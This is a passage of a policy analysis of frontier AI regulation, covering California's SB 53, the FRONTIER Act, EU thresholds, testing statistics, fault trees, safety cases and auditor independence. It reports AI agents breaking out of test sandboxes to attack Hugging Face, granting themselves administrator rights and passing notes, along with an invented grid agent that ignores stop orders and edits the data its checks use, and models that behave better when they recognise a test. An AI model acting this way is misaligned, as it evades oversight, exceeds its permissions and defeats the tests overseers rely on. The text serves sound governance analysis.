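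This is a serious objection to broad AI laws that apply to every business with a chatbot. It is much weaker against frontier rules, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford the paperwork. Frontier rules could still hurt small firms indirectly, because if a rule delays a better model by two months, every start-up that builds on that model waits too.

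American politicians seem to raise competition with China more readily than any other objection. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China" by regulating through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The payoff table applies to countries as well as companies, and no higher authority can penalize both the United States and China. American rules would also do nothing about the Chinese models that most attackers using ARTEX preferred.

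How far a rule would set a country back depends on what it requires. A two-month test before each release would put the country about two months behind, and the delays don't add up as long as work on the next model continues during the test. A ban on training would set it back much further. Some rules would help the United States keep its lead. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to publish how they protect their model weights. Theft of those weights would wipe out an advantage that cost billions to build. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, though he offers no proof.

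### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California lawmakers debated most of these arguments in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower follow-up bill by Wiener.

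| Duty of the developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and size and ignored where people used them. He argued that a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems behave. Start-ups and open-model developers worried that nobody could define an "unreasonable" risk in advance and that companies would find out in court what counted as one.

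SB 53 settled the disagreement about uncertainty by requiring developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, without having the state decide whether the risk is acceptable. Wiener addressed the complaint about small firms by limiting the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. He did not adopt Newsom's point about small specialised models, and SB 53 still uses computing power as the first test of which models it covers.

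SB 53 passed because it dropped SB 1047's most demanding requirements. If a developer publishes a weak plan and follows it, California has little basis to object under this law. But SB 1047 had a gap too, because its ban on models with unreasonable risks exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. SB 1047's requirement for a working shutdown might have been more useful, though OpenAI could already stop its agents and mainly failed to notice that it needed to.

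### Whether federal law should override state rules

Congress can pass laws that override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act is intended as a compromise that sets federal duties and limits what states may add.

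As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

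Supporters of federal preemption want developers to have one rulebook. Schruers points out that states could define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws demand age checks while restricting the personal data needed to carry them out. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and the burden of a few similar frontier laws on a handful of rich developers must be much smaller.

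Opponents don't trust Congress to keep up. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December that states had acted because Congress had not. An earlier draft of the package, from June 2026, would have imposed a three-year block on state rules about how developers build models. Fiefia objected, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws.

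The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft, and its federal duties would exceed California's. Large developers would face annual audits, and the largest would also face continuing outside assessment. Many Americans would therefore gain protection at first. But if another incident showed that auditors should also inspect the sandboxes where developers test their agents, states could not require those inspections, and the change would have to wait for federal officials or Congress.

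On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. This answers Fiefia's objection but gives up much of the uniformity that industry wanted. It also creates a new question for the courts, raised in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), about who decides whether a state law is "more protective". A state might require the five largest developers to report incidents within three days, while federal law gave every developer fifteen, so the state law would be stricter on timing and the federal law would cover more developers.

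Any version would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Even if all of them voted to override a veto, they would need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks winning those votes at today's level of concern would be hard, or would mean weakening the rules until they were not especially useful.

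## Which developers, models and events the rules cover

Congress or any state that regulates frontier AI has to decide which companies and models its rules cover. A list of dangerous models by name would leave out those that haven't been built yet, so legislators have used five tests, alone or in combination: the computing power used for training, the developer's revenue, the cost of development, the model's measured ability, and what people use the model for.

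The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). For example, a program that screens job applicants is "high-risk" because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but a general-purpose model may be risky before anyone knows how customers will use it. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and the most powerful general-purpose models to a jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military.

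### Four laws and two compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that computers perform to train a model. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then multiplying the result by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but below the American states' threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The state laws also count later training. If the developer used another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the state laws would cover the model too.

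California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's definitions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats them almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The EU's rule, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, considers both a model's compute and its capabilities.

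| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same as California | Models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and others that the Commission designates |
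| Developers with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Same | Every provider of such a model, whatever its revenue |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident with a listed cause | Same | Same | Significant impact on the EU market, with no minimum number of deaths or euros |
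| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits a year later | 2 August 2025; the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 |

The three states' thresholds are so similar that a developer covered in California or New York will almost certainly be covered in Illinois if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

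A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has fewer duties under the state laws than a large one. It must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would not face them.

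### Dangerous models below the line, harmless ones above it

More efficient training weakens a fixed compute threshold. Suppose training a model that can break into a bank's whole network takes 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, and better methods halve that number every year. After two years, a developer could train a model with the same ability using 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The state laws apply only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so they would not cover the new model, even though it would be just as dangerous to the bank.

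Developers also use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers and passes on some of its abilities with relatively little compute. The state laws count compute used to modify an earlier model, but they don't mention compute used to train a separate model whose answers serve as training data. They also cover only models with broad training data and general abilities. A model trained solely on virus genomes would probably fall outside them, however much compute it took. The exclusion of such specialized models was part of Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

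A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as computing becomes cheaper. In 2024, a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. Some of these will be well behind the frontier when they reach the market. Raising the threshold would exempt them from the extra duties, but it would also exempt any efficient model with dangerous abilities.

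The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission's research arm published studies on the compute thresholds in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note then listed a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi found in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, despite requests from experts and EU governments. The version of the Act in force in late July still had the old threshold.

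California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour compute, which is probably why legislators keep using it despite its faults.

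Revenue is easier to check than compute but is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a frontier model and sell nothing, and the state laws would not treat it as a large developer. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028 would not have the full duties until January 2029. Because the state laws also require high compute, the revenue test mostly exempts small firms and universities and doesn't extend the rules to harmless models below the compute threshold.

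New York's original bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a compute cost above $100 million, but the final version adopted California's coverage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). A cost threshold goes out of date when chips become cheaper. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the same training costs $69 million and the law would no longer cover the model. A wasteful developer could also exceed the cost threshold with a mediocre model.

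Measured ability is closer than compute to what legislators care about, and the EU uses it to correct the compute test in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be the deciding factor. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. But a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test, and one that does well on written biology questions may be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. Developers also can't measure an ability until they have trained the model.

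Rules based on use would cover the grid agent in the invented blackout even if it ran on a small, cheap model, because critical infrastructure is one of the EU's high-risk uses. They would not obviously cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were taking a test, not working for a power company or a bank. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU also postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as employment and critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, while the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

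### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
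- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

An earlier draft set the first number at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Lowering it to 50 makes less difference than it seems, because the list of causes excludes many events regardless of their size.

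The invented blackout would very likely count under the law if 80 people died of cold, the agent ran on a frontier model and the risk was foreseeable. The agent evaded its user's control by continuing to switch lines after engineers ordered it to stop. The saboteur and the neighbouring companies also played a part, but the law requires only that the model contribute materially.

Suppose a man with some training in chemistry uses a frontier model to make a nerve agent and kills 60 people. This fits the definition unless the model's information was already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. The exclusion would apply if the man could have copied the same instructions from a textbook. The case is harder if the model gathered facts from forty published papers and corrected his mistakes as he worked, because only the individual facts were public. A court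 would have to decide whether those facts were similar enough to the help the model gave him.

Finally, suppose a frontier model writes an update for a payments company. Engineers review and install it, the update crashes the company's servers, and shops lose $2 billion in sales because they can't take cards for a day. The outage would not count, because nobody built a weapon and the model attacked no one and did what its users told it to do. Lost sales also may not be "damage to, or loss of, property". The law expressly excludes falls in the value of shares.

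The same gap applies to deaths. If the triage tool that ten hospitals shared wrongly rated strokes as minor and 200 patients died, the error would not be a listed cause either. A flash crash would fall outside the definitions for two reasons. The losses would be in share prices, and every program might be under its owner's control. The state definitions therefore cover misuse and loss of control reasonably well, but leave out most common-mode failures and most chain reactions between automated systems.

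There is a good argument for leaving them out. A model's developer can't foresee every fault in its customers' software, and the hospital or payments company is better placed to test its own systems. Treating each large outage as a frontier AI catastrophe would also overwhelm officials with cases that have little to do with the model. But leaving them out means relying on sector rules for hospitals, banks and their suppliers, and in the United States those rules have large gaps.

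The words "single incident" create another gap. If criminals used one model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, they would take $2 billion, but the thefts might count as a single incident only if they were part of one campaign.

The EU's definition avoids these problems by being vague. It covers risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and can have a significant impact on the EU market, according to Commission guidelines reported by PPC Land (2025). The definition could include the payment outage, but its vagueness will make it harder for developers to know in advance which risks the Commission expects them to assess.

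### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A law that applied only after a model's release would not have covered that model.

SB 53 covers internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment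 of catastrophic risk from internal use.

These duties had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They require a developer to describe and report what it does, but they set no minimum standard for isolating a test or monitoring the agents in it. The summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't specify how many assessments a developer must make. A developer must publish a report on a model's risks only when it makes the model available to outsiders other than evaluators. New York and Illinois have nearly the same rules, except that a developer there needs officials' agreement to use a schedule other than every three months.

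The EU AI Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before then. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the recital's next sentence, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, says that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

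Apollo Research argues that the Act covers much internal use. Frontier developers usually build an internal model into a larger system with tools and permissions, and under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its developer puts such a system into service. The Act's definition of putting a system into service supports this reading because it includes a company's own use. However, the definition refers to use in the EU, so the Act would be hard to apply to a test in a Californian data centre. Recitals also help judges interpret the Act but don't create duties by themselves, whereas the exclusion for research is in the Act's binding articles.

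The EU may at least hear about a large model early, because a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. But the Commission wouldn't learn from a notification about a model's size that agents were passing notes during a test.

Developers need to find dangerous abilities before customers do, and heavy paperwork could discourage them from looking, so there is a sensible reason to exempt research. The breaches of 2026 weaken the case for a complete exemption, because the tests themselves harmed outsiders. Legislators could instead cover only tests in which capable agents can run code and might reach the internet. This would spare most laboratory work, but someone would still have to decide whether a sandbox was really closed, a judgment that both OpenAI and Anthropic got wrong.

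### How much risk to accept

None of the four laws sets a numerical threshold for probability. Under SB 53, a "material" risk of 60 deaths could mean a yearly chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Regulators of other dangerous technologies use tolerable-risk thresholds, which limit the expected frequency of a given accident. American nuclear regulators, for example, use a benchmark of one severe core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

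Under the stricter benchmark for large airliners, any single system failure that would cause a catastrophe should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Aviation authorities derived this figure from the accident record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. The authorities assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them.

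The same arithmetic works for AI. If society accepts one catastrophe in 10,000 years from ten similar developers, each developer has a budget of 1 in 100,000 a year. If each runs five equally risky models, the budget for one model is 1 in 500,000 a year. The expected number of catastrophes adds up this way even if the developers' failures are linked. But each developer's budget shrinks when competitors enter the market. With twenty developers instead of ten, it would halve, and a company that had changed nothing might exceed it.

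A developer can't use its safety record to prove that it meets such a budget, since that would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If a dangerous loss of cooling happens once in ten years, and the main and backup pumps each fail to start 1 time in 100, the reactor overheats about once in 100,000 years. This assumes that no single cause, such as a flood, disables both pumps.

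AI developers have no comparable table of failure rates. A new model can behave differently from the last one, attackers change their methods when a safeguard works, and several safeguards may share a weakness that nobody has measured. For such reasons, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company might, for instance, add safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company can test for that ability more reliably than it can estimate the yearly probability of an epidemic. SB 53 takes a similar approach but lets each large developer choose its own capability thresholds.

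Risk calculations can be wrong even in a mature industry. At least five nuclear power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of these were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the cooling of several reactors at once.

Rough estimates can still show that a risk is far too high. The experts in the MIT study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at the equivalent of nearly 5% a year without new measures. Even if they overestimated it a hundredfold, the true risk would be almost five times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Showing that a risk is below the limit takes much better evidence, so for now a numerical threshold would be more useful for refusing a model than for approving one.

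## Testing, safety cases and independent audit

Developers write their capability thresholds and the accompanying tests into their safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counts twelve of these frameworks and traces them to its own 2023 proposal.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer is training a model to run agents for hospitals, banks and electricity companies. The developer's safety framework starts with a list of risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. During training and before release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities. For example, they give it 200 problems in planning laboratory work and let it attack practice networks. They also test its tendencies, such as whether an agent stays within its permissions when a task turns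 out to be impossible.

The framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60% of the biology problems, and this one solves 68%. The developer therefore adds a filter, gives detailed biology answers only to verified laboratories, and pays specialists to try to get past both measures. A committee then reads the results and decides whether to release the model.

California's SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both cover these steps. The Code is voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and one that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, has to show this another way.

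| Step | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the risks | Cover catastrophic risk as the law defines it | Cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for other risks | Which scenarios to examine |
| Test | Describe how it assesses dangerous abilities and uses outside testers | Run up-to-date tests, normally with independent outside testers as well | Most of the tests and the number of trials |
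| Compare with a threshold | Describe its thresholds | Define acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin | Where the threshold lies |
| Add safeguards | Describe them and how it reviews them | Make them hold up against people who try to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
| Decide | Review the results before release or extensive internal use, and publish a summary at release | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, and send the Commission a report | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

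SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer in the example could have set its threshold at 70%, released the same model without extra safeguards, and complied with the law. This would be harder under the Code, because signatories have to justify their thresholds to the Commission, which can ask for more information or run its own tests on the model.

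A developer also decides which of its practices go into the document that the law enforces. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Keeping those practices in a separate document may make it easier to drop them later. The new framework's processes apply to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model gets around oversight. It matters which internal models are covered, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model.

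*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found six weaknesses in the first version of Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework, but several of the weaknesses apply to safety frameworks in general. One is that developers assess models separately, but someone could combine two models that each fall below the threshold. An attacker might plan a break-in with one model and write the malicious code with another. Kasirzadeh also asked who is responsible for a false negative, when a developer classes a model as less dangerous than it is. She suggested tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its classifications.

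### What a clean test record proves

Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model hacks into a simulated bank's computer system once, it has the ability, but a hundred failed attempts could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers gave it poor tools.

Test results can put an upper limit on how often a system fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula used earlier for years without a catastrophe. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* independent, representative trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, the developer needs about 300 clean trials to show a rate below 1% and about 3 million to show a rate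 below one in a million.

If each trial is an eight-hour agent task, 3 million trials take 24 million hours, or 100 days with 10,000 agents running at once. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. Even one in a million is a high rate for a popular product, because if customers give the agents 10 million tasks a day, it means ten failures a day.

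A smaller test could easily have missed the break-ins that Anthropic found in 2026, in 6 of 141,006 test runs. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 tests would have had about a 65% chance of seeing none. The 95% interval around Anthropic's figure runs from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000, but even that is too precise, because four of the six runs hit the same organisation and were hardly independent. If those four count as one event, the interval runs from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000.

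Repetition causes the same problem in planned tests. Suppose the 3 million trials consist of 3,000 different tasks, each repeated 1,000 times. If failures depend mostly on the task, the repeats add little information, and the developer has the equivalent of about 3,000 trials. The limit is then 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1 million.

### Why AI tests are rarely representative

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only 300,000 of the 3 million trials are then informative, and the limit rises to 1 in 100,000. If it recognises 99.9%, the limit is 1 in 1,000.

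Nobody knows how often current models recognize that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are more than a year old, and Bengio and colleagues report that the ability is growing. Models also mistake real use for a test, as Mythos 5 did when it took a real network for a simulation.

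Test results also depend on the software and instructions around the model. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into outside systems far less readily in the set-up of its commercial products. A hospital that connects a model to its own patient records creates a set-up that the developer never tested, so the developer's results may not apply there.

Averages over several models can also mislead. Across seven models, the British AISI's tests found an 8% rate of unauthorised actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Mythos 5 took nearly all of those actions, so the average is too high for most of the models and probably too low for Mythos 5.

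Finally, a test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. If the next two models solve 97% and 99% of the 200 biology problems, the scores don't show whether the second can also do something that the problems don't test. Developers therefore include tasks that no model can solve yet. The agents mostly discussed such tasks around the time of the attack on Hugging Face, so harder tests also need stronger containment.

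### A fault tree for the grid agent

Nuclear and aviation engineers can't run 3 million trials to measure how often an accident happens either, so they calculate its frequency with a fault tree, the tool that Critch and Russell used to sort AI failures. They add the frequencies of events that could each cause the accident alone, and multiply when several things must go wrong together.

Suppose the grid agent from the invented blackout orders a dangerous switch five times a year, four times because it misjudges the load on a line and once because it follows a hidden command. An engineer has to approve each order and mistakenly approves 1 dangerous order in 50. An automatic limiter is meant to block any dangerous switch the engineer approves, but it fails 1 time in 100. The expected frequency of a blackout is 5 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years.

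Engineers can also use the tree to find shared causes of failure. Suppose the approving engineer and the limiter both rely on a database of line loads that the agent can edit, and in 1 out of 100 misjudgements the agent writes its wrong figure there. Both checks then pass the order. This happens about once in 25 years, so the permission to edit the database makes blackouts roughly 40 times as frequent. Removing that permission would reduce the risk more than adding a second approving engineer who reads the same database.

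Multiplying the rates is riskier with AI agents than with pumps. A broken pump doesn't switch off its backup, but an agent might remove a safeguard that gets in the way of its task. Some of OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator rights. A saboteur can also wait until the limiter is down for maintenance.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from nuclear power, aviation, finance and biological laboratories, and concluded that fault trees on their own may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks. They also discuss alternatives such as system-theoretic process analysis, in which an analyst asks how a control could fail to have its intended effect. For example, an engineer might correctly reject an order from an AI agent, and the agent might resubmit it until a tired colleague on the next shift accepts it. A list of component failures would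 miss this because no component has failed.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used them. British law, for example, requires the operators of offshore oil platforms to write one. This rule followed the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people.

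A safety case for the grid agent might start with the claim that, on this company's network, the agent will cause a major blackout less than once in 1,000 years. The company would then support that claim with narrower ones:

- The agent can't edit the data that the limiter and the approving engineer use. The evidence is an inspection of its permissions and an attempt by specialists to get around them.
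- The limiter fails less than 1 time in 100. The evidence is 500 test trips without a failure, which put the rate below about 0.6%.
- Engineers catch at least 49 dangerous orders in 50. The evidence is an exercise in which managers slip false orders in among the real ones.

A safety case has an advantage over a test score because a critic can challenge each step. She might point out that the engineers knew about the exercise and paid more attention than usual. The case also expires when a new model or a new kind of switch makes some of the evidence out of date.

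Developers can argue that a model can't do something dangerous, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it fails once the model gains the ability. After that, a safety case depends on safeguards and the model's tendencies, which are much harder to measure.

On 28 September 2026, two months after it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring unexpected behaviour. The proposal would move the check from release to training. In an earlier survey of 51 experts, cited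 by Koessler and Schuett, 94% agreed that developers should assess risks before training as well as before release.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A safety case covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the training run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

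By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The company also trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to escape. OpenAI set these rules itself and can relax them.

### When a safety case becomes advocacy

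A team that has to argue that its system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that safety cases invite this confirmation bias. She argues that engineers learn more by trying to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the safety case less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the document had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and they had come to treat the safety case as paperwork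 to confirm it.

An AI developer has more money at stake in the answer than the Nimrod team did, and its models have a much shorter record. OpenAI's dissent report responds directly to this problem and is probably the most useful part of its guidelines. But the dissenter works for the same company and may own its shares. The staff who advised in June that a test need not stop also worked for OpenAI, and nobody had told them to defend it. A dissenter who doesn't depend on the company would be more convincing.

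### What happens when the audited company pays

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's audit laws, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Outsiders may also object to something a company built on purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) gives the example of American Airlines, which once ran a booking system for travel agents that listed its own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. After an audit exposed this, the airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system in order to favor its own flights.

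The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Credit ratings provide a fairly clean test of whether this matters. In 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issued bonds, as its competitor Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, and the difference disappeared afterwards. Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds where its conflict of interest was larger, such as those expected to bring in higher fees.

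*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in an experiment on pollution audits at several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories usually hired their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

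This is strong evidence for assigned auditors, but the researchers changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come partly from the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure again than the adequacy of a safety case. A second team could rerun a developer's tests of what its AI system can do, but it couldn't use a repeat test to check a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

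Letting developers choose their auditors can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model is a borderline case, and each of five auditors has an independent 50% chance of approving it. A developer that learns all five auditors' likely verdicts before hiring one has a 97% chance of finding one who would approve. If the auditor is assigned at random, the chance of approval is 50%.

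| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
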